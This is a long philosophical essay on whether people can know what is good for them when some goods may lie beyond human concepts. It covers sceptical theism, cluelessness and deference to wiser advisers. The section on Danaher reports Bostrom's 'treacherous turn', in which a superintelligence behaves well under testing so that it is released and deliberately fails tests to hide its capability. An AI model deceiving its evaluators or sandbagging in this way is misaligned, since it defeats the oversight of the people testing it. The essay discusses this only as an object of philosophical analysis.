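So far this is a proposal, and the paper doesn't report finding any xeno-representations. Researchers have mostly found familiar concepts inside language models, such as refusal and truthfulness, perhaps because the models learned from human writing. But Pierucci and colleagues point out that researchers usually choose a human concept first and then search for it, so they would tend to miss anything else, just as Eddington's fisherman missed fish smaller than the holes in his net.

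Even a confirmed xeno-representation might not stay beyond human understanding, because people can develop concepts they lack. Sexual harassment, for example, had no adequate name until a group of women came up with one. Pierucci and colleagues themselves hope that people could eventually understand some of these patterns.

### Could something be good for us if we could never appreciate it?

A theorem can be true even if nobody ever understands it, but it is less obvious that something can be good for Joan if no human could appreciate it.

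Joan doesn't need a concept of something to benefit from it. A three-month-old baby has no concept of love but still benefits from being loved, and enjoys being held and sung to. Similarly, a more capable mind might have a concept of something valuable in Joan's long phone calls that no human could learn to define. Her calls would be good in that way even if she couldn't say so.

Conversely, someone born without a sense of smell can learn the chemistry of coffee and know that other people love its aroma, but can't enjoy it. Vlerick and Boudry's distinction is less comforting here, because being able to represent a pleasure isn't enough to have it, whereas a physicist who can represent four dimensions without picturing them has most of what physics requires.

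Suppose Joan could never enjoy or come to want a certain good, however much she learned. A more capable mind tells her that the path she traces across the Earth during her life forms a pattern of enormous worth, though no human could ever see why it matters. Hedonists would say that the pattern is not good for her, because it gives her no pleasure. It also fails Railton's requirement that a person's good be something she could find attractive if she were rational and informed.

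An objective list theorist could say that the pattern makes Joan's life better. But it is hard to explain why it would be good for her, rather than just good in itself or for the beings who admire it. Parfit suggested a compromise on which a person's good consists in things like knowledge and beauty together with wanting or enjoying them. On that view, the pattern would not benefit Joan either.

There might also be goods that Joan could never have. In an essay on death, Nagel describes an intelligent man whose brain injury leaves him as contented as a well-fed baby. We think something terrible has happened to him, even though he doesn't mind, because he has lost the life he could have had. But we don't think it is a misfortune for a mole that it can't see a sunset, because moles were never able to appreciate one. If a good is permanently beyond humans, Joan is more like the mole than like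 the injured man.

The argument for doubt therefore faces a tension. The further a good is beyond human reach, the more plausible it is that no human could conceive of it, but the less plausible it is that Joan's life goes badly without it. A value realist could escape this tension by appealing to values other than Joan's own good. For example, Joan might wrong other beings in a way that no human could ever recognise, and her act could be wrong even if nobody could blame her for it.

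### What would count as evidence?

If people failed to learn a concept, that would be weak evidence that they never could, for the reason Hossenfelder gives. The evidence would be stronger if several independently trained machines used the concept successfully and well-taught people with plenty of time and good tools still couldn't learn it.

An explanation of the failure would be stronger evidence. Most people have three kinds of colour-detecting cells in their eyes. If two lights affect all three kinds equally, they look the same, and no amount of practice will change that. Many birds have a fourth kind of cell and can tell some of these lights apart. Nobody has a comparable account of how humans form concepts. If psychologists developed one and used it to show that humans could not form a concept that a machine was using, they would have a good case for closure. They would also have to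 rule out ways round the limit, since people can distinguish the two lights with an instrument that measures wavelengths.

To look for evidence against permanent limits, researchers could try to teach people the concepts that Schut and colleagues discarded, starting with those that clearly helped AlphaZero win. A comparison group could practise on unrelated puzzles of the same difficulty. If people kept learning concepts that nobody had selected for being teachable, permanent limits would look less likely. Deutsch's case would also be stronger if researchers found a genuine xeno-representation and people later learned to use it themselves.

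Chess players can check whether an idea wins games. The closest equivalent for value might be a good that nobody could describe in existing terms but that people came to treasure after learning to appreciate it. This would show that the good was not permanently beyond us, though a value realist could still ask whether people were right to treasure it.

The result would be harder to interpret if people could appreciate the good only after changing their brains. Hossenfelder thinks such changes might overcome some of our present limits. McGinn could then say that the concept had been closed to the unaltered human mind, while Deutsch could say that humans had found a way to understand it. Joan would have to decide whether her judgment after the operation could still count as her own.

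## Does ignorance of some goods undermine judgements about the goods we know?

Even if no idea is permanently beyond humans, there may well be goods that nobody has recognised yet. If there are, Joan might doubt only her guesses about what else is good, or she might also doubt that her friends are good for her, and even that she ought to help someone in danger. Philosophers of religion have looked most closely at how far such doubt spreads, because sceptical theists want to say that nobody can tell whether God has a good reason to let a fawn burn to death, but that people can still tell right from wrong.

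### When seeing nothing is evidence

Rowe argued that because nobody can see a good reason for the fawn's suffering, there probably isn't one. Wykstra called this a "noseeum" inference, after a biting insect that is usually too small to see. Joan makes the same kind of inference when she looks over her life, sees nothing seriously wrong with it and concludes that nothing is.

Some noseeum inferences, which conclude that something is absent because we don't see it, are reasonable. In *God, Evil, and Suffering*, Howard-Snyder (1999) compares looking for milk in his fridge with looking for slugs in his garden from the kitchen window. If he sees no milk, there is probably none. But he would see no slugs even if the garden were full of them.

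Wykstra tells these cases apart with a principle called CORNEA (the Condition of Reasonable Epistemic Access). According to this principle, it is reasonable to believe something on some evidence only if it is reasonable to think that the evidence would probably have been different if the belief were false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a doctor who drops a needle, looks at it and says it is free of bacteria. The needle would look the same if bacteria covered it, so looking at it doesn't justify the doctor's claim. Wykstra thought Rowe was in the doctor's position, because God's reasons would probably be as invisible to us as a parent's reasons are to a baby.

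Critics objected that CORNEA seems to forbid some reasonable inferences. Suppose a nursery tells a father that his child has slept at nap time every day for three months. He can reasonably infer that the child will sleep today. But the record would be the same even if the child didn't sleep today, so CORNEA seems to forbid the inference. Wykstra and Timothy Perrine therefore restated the condition in terms of probability. On their version, the chance of having the evidence if the belief is false must be below one half. They argue that this allows the inference about the nap, though philosophers still disagree about whether it solves the problem.

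How much an unsuccessful search should change our minds depends on how likely we would be to miss a hidden good. Suppose we start with even odds that there is a hidden good, and that we would miss it 95% of the time. Out of 200 such cases, 100 contain a hidden good and 100 don't. We find nothing in all 100 cases without one and in 95 of the cases with one, or 195 cases in total. After an unsuccessful search, the probability that there is no hidden good is therefore 100/195, or about 51%. If we would miss a hidden good only 20% of the time, the probability is 100/120, or about 83%.

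In *Sceptical Theism and Evidential Arguments from Evil*, Almeida and Oppy dispute Wykstra's early claim that suffering should not reduce anyone's confidence in God at all. They point out that even a small difference in probability, such as between 50% and 51%, is still a difference, so the claim could be right only if we were certain to find no reason for the suffering. They imagine that we discover a billion inhabited planets in our galaxy, where trillions of intelligent beings live in unrelieved misery for no purpose we can think of. On Wykstra's early view, this discovery would be no evidence at all against God. He later withdrew the claim.

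Many people's failure to find a hidden good is weaker evidence against it if the same thing could hide it from all of them. This may be the case, since people have similar brains. If 100 people searched independently and each had a 95% chance of missing a hidden good, the chance that they would all miss it would be only about 0.6%, and their failure would leave us more than 99% sure that there was nothing to find. Perrine and Wykstra make a related point about sunrises. One sunrise is enough to refute the theory that the Earth circles the sun with the same side always facing it, but a thousand more do nothing to refute the theory that the Earth spins as it goes round.

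Joan would soon notice if her daughter stopped eating or her friends stopped calling, so the fact that she has noticed no such problem is strong evidence that there isn't one. But she could lack a good that no human has conceived without ever noticing, so her not having noticed is very weak evidence that her life isn't missing one.

### Are the goods we know typical?

Rowe also argued in another way. No good we know of would justify God in permitting the fawn's suffering, he said, so probably no good would. Michael Bergmann replied that we have no good reason to think any of the following:

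1. The possible goods we know of are representative of all the possible goods there are.
2. The possible evils we know of are representative of all the possible evils there are.
3. The known cases in which a good can't exist unless someone permits an evil are representative of all such cases.

We know that forgiveness requires a wrong to forgive. Other goods may require evils in ways nobody has noticed, so Rowe could know every good there is and still not see that one of them required God to permit the fire.

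A gardener who has grown many kinds of hot pepper and never seen one flower in early spring can reasonably infer that none do, but a gardener who has grown only habaneros can't. Howard-Snyder (2009), in *Epistemic Humility, Arguments from Evil, and Moral Skepticism*, argues that our knowledge of goods is more like the second gardener's knowledge of peppers. A random sample gives every member of the group an equal chance of selection, but a good we lack the concepts to understand has no chance of being among the goods we know. Our sample could be random only if we had the concepts for every good there is, and it would be extraordinary luck if evolution had given us all of them.

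Howard-Snyder is in doubt about whether the known goods are representative, but he doesn't claim that they are unrepresentative. He is likewise in doubt about whether the number of Douglas firs in a certain park is odd, without being inclined to think it is even.

He also points out that a sample can be representative in one way and not in another. Microsoft's employees are representative of humanity in which planet they come from, but not in how much they earn. Rowe's argument requires known goods to be representative of all goods in whether they could justify God in permitting evil. Joan's belief about her friends doesn't require known goods to be representative in any way, because she isn't drawing a conclusion about other goods. Similarly, a gardener who has grown only habaneros can know that they are hot, even though she can't say when other peppers flower.

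### The argument from complexity

Howard-Snyder has a further reason to expect hidden goods, besides the history of moral progress. It runs roughly as follows.

1. Some things are better partly because they are more complex. A Mozart violin concerto is better than "Chopsticks", and the best kinds of love are better than puppy love.
2. Only a very great good could justify God in permitting so much terrible suffering.
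3. So it would not be surprising if that good were very complex.
4. Complexity can prevent us from recognising value. A child can see what is good about a comic book but not about *The Brothers Karamazov*.
5. So it would not be surprising if we couldn't recognise the good that justifies God.

The third step is the least secure, because a good such as relief from agony can be great without being complex. This objection does not defeat Howard-Snyder's conclusion, since he says only that a hidden good of this kind would not be surprising.

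Howard-Snyder's examples are fairly encouraging for Joan. He says that a child can recognise the value of a friendship with the boy next door but not the full value of the parents' love for each other. The child misses something but is not wrong about the friendship. He adds that adults who think about the people they love may discover that the love is more valuable than they had realised. But complexity can hide faults. He mentions long arguments whose validity is hard to judge. Similarly, a long friendship can contain a pattern of selfishness that neither friend has noticed.

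### Could God be deceiving us about the Earth?

Critics argue that sceptical theists can't confine their doubt to God's reasons for permitting evil. Suppose God made the Earth quite recently and gave it every appearance of great age. An atheist can dismiss this idea because it requires a God, but a sceptical theist can't dismiss it on the grounds that God seems to have no reason to deceive us on such a scale. Sceptical theists hold that our failure to see a reason doesn't show that God has none, so on their view God might have unknown reasons for deceiving people about almost anything.

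Bergmann answers that people can know things without first ruling out that God is deceiving them. Some philosophers think we are entitled to trust our senses until we have evidence that they are misleading us. If so, geologists can learn the age of the Earth from rocks without first asking whether God has a reason to deceive them. This answer helps less with beliefs that people hold only on God's word, such as belief in an eternal afterlife.

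Joan could give a similar answer about her friends. She didn't come to value them by checking that no possible mind knew of a reason not to, so she may not need to check that now. This answer works only if we are entitled to trust some judgements of value as we trust our senses, and a sceptic about value will deny that. But in one respect Joan is in a better position than a sceptical theist, because she believes only that a mind with the power to deceive everyone and with reasons nobody can see is possible, while the theist believes that one exists.

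### Could Joan decide to save a drowning child?

Almeida and Oppy argue that sceptical theism would also make it impossible to reason about what to do. Suppose Joan sees a child drowning in a pond and could easily pull him out. Her reasoning might go like this.

1. I have a reason to pull him out.
2. I have found no reason not to.
3. So there is no reason not to.
4. So, all things considered, I should pull him out.

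Step 3 is a noseeum inference. If our ignorance of goods prevents Rowe from concluding that God has no reason to let the fawn burn, it should also prevent Joan from concluding that she has no reason to let the child drown. She could still say that drowning is bad and that she has some duty to prevent it. But she could not rule out that an unknown good outweighs that duty, so she would never reach step 4.

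Almeida and Oppy also give an example unrelated to value. A man is deciding whether to have Weetbix for breakfast. His choice might determine who wins the next federal election, through a chain of causes that would be obvious to a better-informed being. He can ignore this possibility because he thinks it extremely unlikely. If he refused to say how likely it was, he would have to take it seriously whatever he ate, and he might as well toss a coin.

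One reply is that God has commanded people to help one another. Almeida and Oppy don't object to a believer who relies on God's commands, but they point out that she is no longer a sceptical theist in their sense, because sceptical theists were supposed to answer Rowe by appealing only to human limits, in a way that atheists could also accept. She also has to explain how she knows what God commands if God may have unknown reasons to deceive us.

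Other sceptical theists distinguish God's reasons from ours. They suggest that the goods we know about may be a poor guide to what God should do but a good guide to what people should do. But we need some reason to believe this. If we know nothing about a good, we don't know whether it depends on God's failure to save the child or on Joan's.

A more promising reply is to compare God to a mother whose son has homework. She could prevent him from getting an embarrassing mark by forcing him to study, but she leaves it to him because she wants him to become responsible. The bad mark does no good in itself, and she would be delighted if he avoided it. God might allow children to fall into ponds so that other people have the opportunity to save them. In that case, Joan would not spoil God's plan by pulling the child out. But this reply assumes that we know what kind of reason God has, and a sceptical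 theist can offer it only as a possibility.

Bergmann also thinks it could be wrong for Joan to let the child drown even if she can't say that an unknown good is unlikely. For example, perhaps only the goods and evils that people know about give them duties. Almeida and Oppy answer that unknown goods might still give Joan permission to do nothing, since people can have rights they have never heard of. Bergmann and Michael Rea (2005) deny that Bergmann's position undermines ordinary moral practice.

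Howard-Snyder replies that sceptical theism does not cause the paralysis, whichever kind of moral theory one accepts. On some theories, whether an act is right depends on all its consequences until the end of time. Anyone who accepts such a theory should be in doubt about most choices, with or without sceptical theism. On other theories, it depends on things people can usually find out, such as whether someone is drowning and whether a bystander can safely help. Anyone who accepts one of those theories can know that Joan should help, whatever unknown goods there may be.

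This may answer the charge against sceptical theism, but it helps Joan only if a theory of the second type is true. If what she should do depends entirely on consequences she can't foresee, her doubts remain, even though they have nothing to do with religion.

### A known advantage and unknown effects

Suppose Joan is deciding whether to spend Saturday with her friends or at work, and the effects she knows about make seeing her friends better by 10. Her choice may also affect goods and evils she knows nothing about. Whether these unknown effects prevent her from deciding depends on what she can say about them. Their expected value is the average of their possible values, weighted by how likely each is.

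| What Joan can say about the expected value of the unknown effects | Total advantage of seeing her friends |
|---|---|
| It is 0. | 10 |
| It is somewhere between −5 and +5. | Between 5 and 15 |
| It is somewhere between −50 and +50. | Between −40 and +60 |

In the first two rows, she should see her friends. In the last row, she can't reach a verdict because the total could be well above or well below zero. Almeida and Oppy describe the extreme case, in which the range runs from minus infinity to plus infinity and no known advantage could be large enough to settle the verdict.

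The first row can apply even if the unknown effects are large. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that they are worth +1,000,000 and an equal chance that they are worth −1,000,000, their expected value is +1,000 − 1,000 = 0. Joan's 10 points still determine the answer, even though the possible effects are 100,000 times as large.

### Lenman's bandit

In *Consequentialism and cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman raises a similar problem about ordinary consequences. He attacks consequentialism, which in the form that concerns him makes the rightness of an act depend on its consequences. As Howard-Snyder retells one of his examples, a bandit called Richard raids a German village in the first century and spares the life of a pregnant woman called Angie. About a hundred generations later, one of her descendants is Adolf Hitler, which Richard could not have known. Much smaller acts,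 perhaps even a harsh word or some raw garlic at dinner, can also have enormous effects, because they change who has children with whom, and when. Lenman concludes that we have almost no idea which of our acts have the best consequences.

Hilary Greaves replied in "Cluelessness" (2016) by distinguishing simple cases from complex ones. In a simple case, Joan can leave for school at 8.15 or 8.16. Leaving at 8.16 might lead to the birth of a tyrant in 300 years, but so might leaving at 8.15, and she has no reason to think that the unforeseen effects favour either choice. Greaves thinks Joan can therefore treat the two possibilities as equally likely, so the unforeseen effects cancel out and she can decide by the effects she can foresee.

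A complex case has real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. If Joan gives money to prevent malaria, she will probably save lives. That may change the population's size, the local economy and what the government spends on health, and each could have good or bad effects for decades. She can't say that the reasons balance exactly, so the last row of the table may describe her position better than the first. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves thinks.

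Cases involving unknown goods could fall on either side of her distinction. If Joan knows only that friendship might interfere with some unknown good, she has as much reason to think that it might promote one. That looks like a simple case. But suppose two people she respects disagree. A monk tells her that attachment to particular people closes the mind to a higher peace, and a poet tells her that it is the only way to reach that peace. She would then have some evidence on each side, and it might be hard to weigh.

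Treating the possibilities as equally likely is also a substantial assumption. We can know of no difference between two possibilities without knowing that they are equally likely. If Joan finds a coin in the street, she may reasonably bet on it as if it were fair, but she doesn't know that it is. A critic can say that Joan should give a range of probabilities instead of a single number. But if she used the widest possible range for everything she couldn't rule out, she couldn't make even everyday decisions, such as what to eat for breakfast.

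### Does it help to make many choices?

*Clues for Consequentialists* uses statistics to answer Lenman. Even if we can't predict the results of a single act, we may have good reason to think some patterns of action tend to have better results than others.

Suppose, for example, that each visit to her friends has a known advantage of 10, and that the unknown effects average 0 with a standard deviation of 100. If the unknown effects follow a bell curve, a single visit has about a 54% chance of turning out better than staying away. Over 1,000 visits, the known advantages add up to 10,000, while the standard deviation of the total is about 3,160, so the chance that the visits do more good than harm overall is about 99.9%.

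This calculation assumes that the unknown effects of each visit are independent, so that good and bad surprises tend to cancel out. It would not help Joan if every visit did the same unseen harm, for example if friendship always closed the mind to some higher good, because the harms would then add up. The statistical reply therefore works better for accidents, such as who meets whom, than for a good that everyone has failed to recognise.

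Some replies to Lenman don't require anyone to predict consequences. An Effective Altruism Forum post, also called *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, argues that we have to settle what matters before we ask whether we can reliably bring it about. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, argues that cluelessness should trouble consequentialists no more than scepticism about knowledge troubles people who believe in a real world. Richard could not have known whether sparing Angie would be for the best in the end, but he didn't need to know that to see that her death would have been terrible for her.

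### Danaher on machines that seem safe

In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, John Danaher (2015) finds a similar pattern of reasoning in arguments about artificial intelligence. He discusses what Bostrom calls the "treacherous turn". Bostrom warns that an unfriendly superintelligence might behave well in every test in a closed environment so that engineers will release it. It might even fail some tests deliberately to hide how capable it is.

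Sceptical theists deny that we can infer from an evil's seeming pointless that it is pointless. Bostrom similarly seems to deny that we can infer from a machine's seeming safe that it is safe. In both cases, the reason is that a much more intelligent mind may have plans we can't detect. Danaher thinks this doubt could spread too, because if a machine can hide its intelligence, existing ones such as Google's self-driving car or IBM's Watson might be doing so.

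He offers two opposite conclusions without choosing between them. Perhaps this consequence is absurd, and Bostrom is taking mere possibilities too seriously. Nobody plans for permanent darkness just because, as Hume pointed out, past sunrises don't prove that the sun will rise tomorrow. Or perhaps Bostrom is right to take these possibilities seriously, in which case people should worry even more than he does and stop all research on artificial intelligence.

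Evidence could help decide between these conclusions. If researchers found that a machine behaved differently when it believed nobody was watching, they would have a specific reason to distrust its good behaviour, just as the factory visitor has one to distrust the colour of the widgets. Without such evidence, they would have to decide how much weight to give the mere possibility of deception.

Danaher notes that the doubt would affect only beliefs about artificial intelligence, whereas believing in God affects nearly everything else a person believes. Engineers who distrust a machine can still trust what they see for themselves. If Joan suspected that a machine was misleading her about her friends, she would have a reason to doubt the machine but not her friends.

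### Moore's reply to sceptics

Joan could also reject the doubt without first working out where it should stop. The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore took this approach in "Four Forms of Scepticism" (1959). He considered arguments that he could not know for certain that he was holding a pencil, and rejected them because he was more certain that he did know this than he was of any of their assumptions.

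Someone can make the same reply about agony. Suppose Joan is 90% sure of each of the three premises of the argument for doubt, and 90% sure that the conclusion follows from them. If these four judgements are independent, the chance that all four are right is 0.9^4, or about 66%. Suppose she is also 99% sure that she knows agony is bad. If the argument would show that she doesn't know this, the two figures can't both be right, because they add up to more than 100%. She has to lower one of them, and it seems more sensible to doubt some step in a philosophical argument than to doubt that she knows agony is bad.

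The factory visitor would be wrong to reason this way. He might say he is surer that the widgets are red than that the superintendent is telling the truth, but he is sure only because they look red. A sceptic can say that Joan's confidence about agony also comes from the faculty in doubt.

But unlike the visitor, whom the superintendent warned, Joan has had no warning. Also, although a white widget can look red, anyone who feels agony is in agony. Joan could in theory still be mistaken in thinking agony is bad for the person who feels it, but it is hard to imagine what she could learn that would show this.

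People who disagree with one another can both use Moore's reply. Almeida and Oppy accept that a believer who is sure that God exists may infer that God has an unknown reason for permitting the fawn's suffering. An atheist who is sure that nothing could justify the suffering may infer that there is no God. So the reply is only as good as a person's grounds for being sure, and people can be sure and still be wrong, as the gentlemen who fought duels were.

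Joan may be nearly as sure that friendship is good as she is that agony is bad. But it would be strange for her to be equally sure that her life as a whole is good, because that judgement depends on many things she could easily have overlooked. Moore's reply is therefore a much better defence of her belief about friendship than of her judgement about her life.

### Could "good" refer to something we mostly miss?

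In *Finite and Infinite Goods* (1999), the philosopher Robert Adams gave a different reason to trust our judgements about what is good. He argued that they can't be mostly wrong, because they help to determine what the word "good" refers to.

He compared "good" with words such as "water". People used "water" long before anyone knew that water is H₂O. The word referred to whatever the stuff in rivers, rain and wells really was, so people could be wrong about its nature, and they could mistake a glass of gin for it. But if someone said that none of the stuff in our rivers had ever been water, and that water existed only on a distant planet, we would think he meant something else by the word. Similarly, if a more capable mind said that kindness, knowledge, pleasure and friendship were not good, and that only prime numbers were, Joan could reasonably suspect that it didn't mean what she means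 by "good".

Adams was a realist who thought that goodness itself is God, and that other things are good because they resemble God. He also insisted that we can always question whether a particular thing we call good really is. His argument supports our judgements as a group, so people could still be badly wrong about duels. But friendship is one of our clearest examples of a good, and it would be hard to stop counting it as one without changing what "good" means.

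Adams's argument assumes that "good" refers to something. People once agreed about many of the features of witches, but the word "witch" referred to nothing. Someone who thinks that nothing is really good can say that "good" is like "witch", and the argument gives them no reason to change their mind. It is aimed at people who accept that there are real goods but think that humans have mostly failed to identify them.

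A more capable mind might also avoid the dispute about words by agreeing that friendship is good in Joan's sense and introducing a new word for what it thinks people should care about instead. Joan would then have to ask why she should care about that, and she couldn't find the answer in the meaning of "good".

Adams's argument is compatible with Bergmann's theses. In 1600, most of what people called water was water, though they had never seen most of the water in the universe. Likewise, most of what we call good may be good even if most good things are unknown to us.

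### A good life and the best possible life

Joan might believe that friendship is good, that her life is good overall, or that no life could be better for her. Unknown goods affect these beliefs very differently.

Joan can judge that friendship is good without knowing what other goods there are, because she is relying on something she has found in friendship. To cast doubt on her judgement, someone would have to explain why friendship seems good to her when it isn't. The existence of another good is no reason to doubt that friendship is good, just as the existence of music is no reason to doubt that food gives pleasure.

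To judge that her life is good overall, a person has to assume that she hasn't missed anything bad enough to outweigh its good parts. She has a fair chance of noticing that her daughter is unhappy or that she has neglected a friend, and other people may tell her if she doesn't. She has much less chance of noticing an evil for which nobody has a concept. But if the human good depends on human nature or human concerns, such an evil could spoil her life only by harming her as a human being or affecting something she would care about.

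If she judges that no possible life could be better for her because she can't think of a better one, she is making a noseeum inference, which treats not seeing something as evidence that it doesn't exist. She should put almost no weight on her failure to think of a better life, since one could easily exist without her having thought of it.

Whether Joan's life can be good if it lacks the greatest unknown goods depends on what we mean by a good life. Suppose her life is worth 60 to her, and a life with some unknown good would be worth 6,000. Her life is still good if a good life is one that contains much more good than bad. But if a good life has to contain most of the good that anyone could have, no human life so far has been good, including hers. Aristotle's requirement that the good life lack nothing is stricter still. Joan can accept that her life would fail his test and still be right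 that it is worth 60.

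## Could humans recognise and use a wiser mind's advice on how to live?

Suppose a more capable mind tells Joan that her life is worth 60 to her and that another life would be worth 6,000, and explains what she would have to change to get it. Bostrom's case for deference implies that she should believe the mind if it is more likely to be right than she is, but she first has to find out whether it is.

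### Choosing between experts

Joan's task is harder if there are two such minds and they disagree. One tells her to give up her friends for a life of contemplation, and the other tells her to see more of them. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls this the novice/2-expert problem. A novice has no opinions on the subject, or doesn't trust her opinions enough to rely on them, and has to decide which expert to believe. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence she might use:

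1. the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's
2. agreement from other experts
3. other experts' assessments of the two, including formal qualifications
4. signs that an expert has an interest in one answer, or a bias towards it
5. the experts' track records

Joan probably couldn't assess the two minds' arguments directly, because they would rely on claims only an expert can check. Goldman thinks a novice can still learn something by watching two experts debate. If one answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. But he warns that skilled debaters can seem better informed than they are. A mind that could out-argue any human might seem well informed whether or not it was.

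Joan would find it easier to look for conflicts of interest. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Joan could ask who built each mind and what they would gain if she took its advice. For example, a company that charges by the hour for conversations with its machine would earn more if she talked to it instead of seeing her friends.

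She might also ask more advisers. Suppose she starts with even odds on a claim, and the first adviser endorses 80% of true claims of this kind and 20% of false ones. Its endorsement multiplies her odds by 80/20, or 4, raising the probability from 50% to 80%. The effect of a second endorsement depends on how the second adviser reached it.

| Second adviser | Joan's odds multiply by | Probability after both endorse the claim |
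|---|---|---|
| Is equally reliable and judges independently | 4 | 94% |
| Checks the first adviser's endorsements, and agrees with 90% of the correct ones and 50% of the mistaken ones | 1.8 | 88% |
| Copies the first adviser | 1 | 80% |

Goldman's example of the last row is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand such followers add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion, and a thousand copies of one machine add none beyond the first. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, argues that followers' agreement can sometimes add evidence. For example, if a follower compared several gurus before choosing one, her choice may be some evidence that he is reliable. Agreement between machines that had learned from much the same human writing would be harder to interpret, since they might share its mistakes.

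Existing AI models don't always give the same moral advice. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports the results of asking two OpenAI models for advice on two well-known dilemmas, 1,000 times each. In the trolley problem, you can pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. o1-mini advised pulling the lever 99.2% of the time. GPT-4o advised it 41.5% of the time and advised against it 30.7% of the time. In the footbridge dilemma, you can save the five only by pushing a man into the trolley's path. GPT-4o never advised this, but o1-mini did 40.1% of the time. Someone who consulted both models would face Goldman's problem, and someone who consulted only GPT-4o about the lever could get either answer.

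### Forecasters and moral advisers

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. A novice can check them because anyone can later verify some claims that only an expert can make today. Few people could say now whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone outside there on that day will know. Someone who is repeatedly right about such things must have some special knowledge, even if the novice has no idea how she does it.

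People can see who won a forecasting contest even if they know nothing about the subjects of the questions. One common scoring method counts an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, subtracts the forecaster's probability, and squares the result. A forecaster who gives rain an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it doesn't, and the lowest average wins. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

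In *Sarah McGrath*, a podcast interview by Pierson and Gibert, the philosopher Sarah McGrath explains that we have no independent way to check moral advice. If two weather apps give different forecasts for the next half hour, you can go outside and see whether it rains. But if Peter Singer, who thinks that the capacity to suffer is what gives a being moral status, disagrees with Christine Korsgaard, who follows Kant, we can compare their answers only with our own moral judgements.

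The philosopher Michael Cholbi calls a closely related difficulty the credentials problem. People who need moral advice can't tell whether it is correct, because anyone who could tell wouldn't need it. *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* (Cholbi, 2018) points out that two quantum physicists don't normally have to trust each other about quantum physics, because each can check what the other says. A layperson instead uses the expert as an "epistemic surrogate", who weighs the evidence for her. Cholbi adds that someone could know a great deal about morality and still be unsuited to the role of moral expert, because other people had no good reason to trust her advice. Similarly, a mind could know everything about the good life and be no use to Joan as an adviser, because she had no good reason to trust it.

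Qualifications aren't enough to identify a moral expert. Singer has suggested that moral experts are people who reason well, understand moral concepts, know the main ethical theories and the relevant facts, and have time to think. McGrath replies that students who paid attention in an introductory course would qualify. Philosophy professors meet these conditions very well and still disagree with one another, so many of them must be wrong.

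McGrath nevertheless thinks that the difference between ethics and other subjects is one of degree. Unrest in a society, for example, is some evidence that the society is unjust. She also suggests that a person can have a kind of moral track record. If you and I have often disagreed, and I have usually come to accept your view after further thought or experience, I have reason to think you are right about the things we disagree on now.

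Joan could keep a record of her disagreements with the mind. Suppose they have disagreed 20 times, and she has since come to agree with it in 15 of those cases. A very persuasive mind could achieve this whether or not its views were true, so she would do better to count only the cases in which events, rather than the mind's arguments, changed her view. For example, if the mind told her she would miss singing in a choir, and she left the choir and did miss it, she would have some evidence of the mind's reliability that didn't depend on its persuasiveness.

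If hedonism were true, she could test a lot of advice this way, because she can fairly easily find out whether she enjoys gardening. But she could not test hedonism itself this way. A mind could have a perfect record of predicting what people will enjoy and still be wrong about whether enjoyment is all that makes a life good. If it told her that her life was worth 60, its record would support its predictions of what she would feel, but not how it turns those feelings into a score.

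### Being right and understanding why

Philosophers disagree about whether Joan should simply adopt the mind's view, even if she has good reason to trust it. They mostly debate what McGrath calls pure moral deference, in which a person accepts someone else's moral view because she thinks they are a better judge of morality, not because they know more facts.

McGrath gives the example of a man who knows all about factory farming and thinks it is fine to eat meat. His wife tells him it is wrong, so he becomes a vegetarian. When people ask him why, he says his wife told him it was wrong. This seems odd, but it wouldn't if he turned left at a junction because his wife, who has a better sense of direction, told him to. *A plea for moral deference* lists some of the words philosophers have used for deferring to others on moral questions, including "off-putting" and "fishy".

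Alison Hills argued in 2009 that people who defer in this way give up moral understanding. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can explain it in her own words and apply the same reasons to new cases. The man in McGrath's example can do neither. If his wife had never mentioned leather shoes, he would have to ask her about them. And he refuses steak because of what she said, not because of what happens to animals.

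David Enoch argued in 2014 that being right can matter more than understanding why. Suppose a person has to decide whether to support a war, and knows that a friend usually judges such questions better than she does. If she insists on relying on her own judgement, she exposes other people to a greater risk of wrongful harm for the satisfaction of working out the answer herself. Enoch can agree with Hills that understanding is valuable, but he denies that it is worth that risk.

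His argument is strongest when Joan's choice affects other people. If the mind tells her that her daughter is miserable at school and should move schools, she has a strong reason to act now and try to understand later. The argument is weaker when the mind tells her how to spend her own evenings, because she bears most of the risk.

Hills's argument also applies to advice about one's own good. Suppose the mind correctly tells Joan that one of her friendships is especially good for her, but not why. If the friend moves abroad, Joan won't know whether phone calls would preserve what was good about the friendship, so she will have to ask again. Heavy deference may also undermine some goods. If Joan phoned her friends only because the mind had told her that friendship was good for her, she would be following correct advice but missing much of what makes friendship good.

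*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers a different explanation of why deference seems suspicious. In one example, John slaps a colleague's face for interpreting his question uncharitably, and his only defence is that Stephanie told him it was morally permissible. Stephanie knows no more about the situation than John does and is no better at thinking about it, so it is unclear why he should take her word over his own judgement. If this is the whole explanation, it would not be suspicious for Joan to defer to a mind that really was a better judge. But the paper also suggests that deference is more suspicious when the subject is more central to a person's sense of identity, and Joan's daughter and friends are among the things most central to hers.

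### Lives that nobody can judge in advance

L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people sometimes can't judge a different life by imagining what it would be like. Some experiences teach you something you can't learn in any other way, such as the taste of a fruit you have never eaten. Some also change what you care about. Paul thinks having a first child often does both. A woman deciding whether to have a first child can't know from imagining motherhood what it will be like for her, and she can't assume that she will still want what she wants now.

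Paul also imagines that you have a single chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all done it, and they say that life as a vampire is wonderful but that you can't understand it while you are human. Joan would be in a similar position if the life worth 6,000 depended on a good that no human has experienced.

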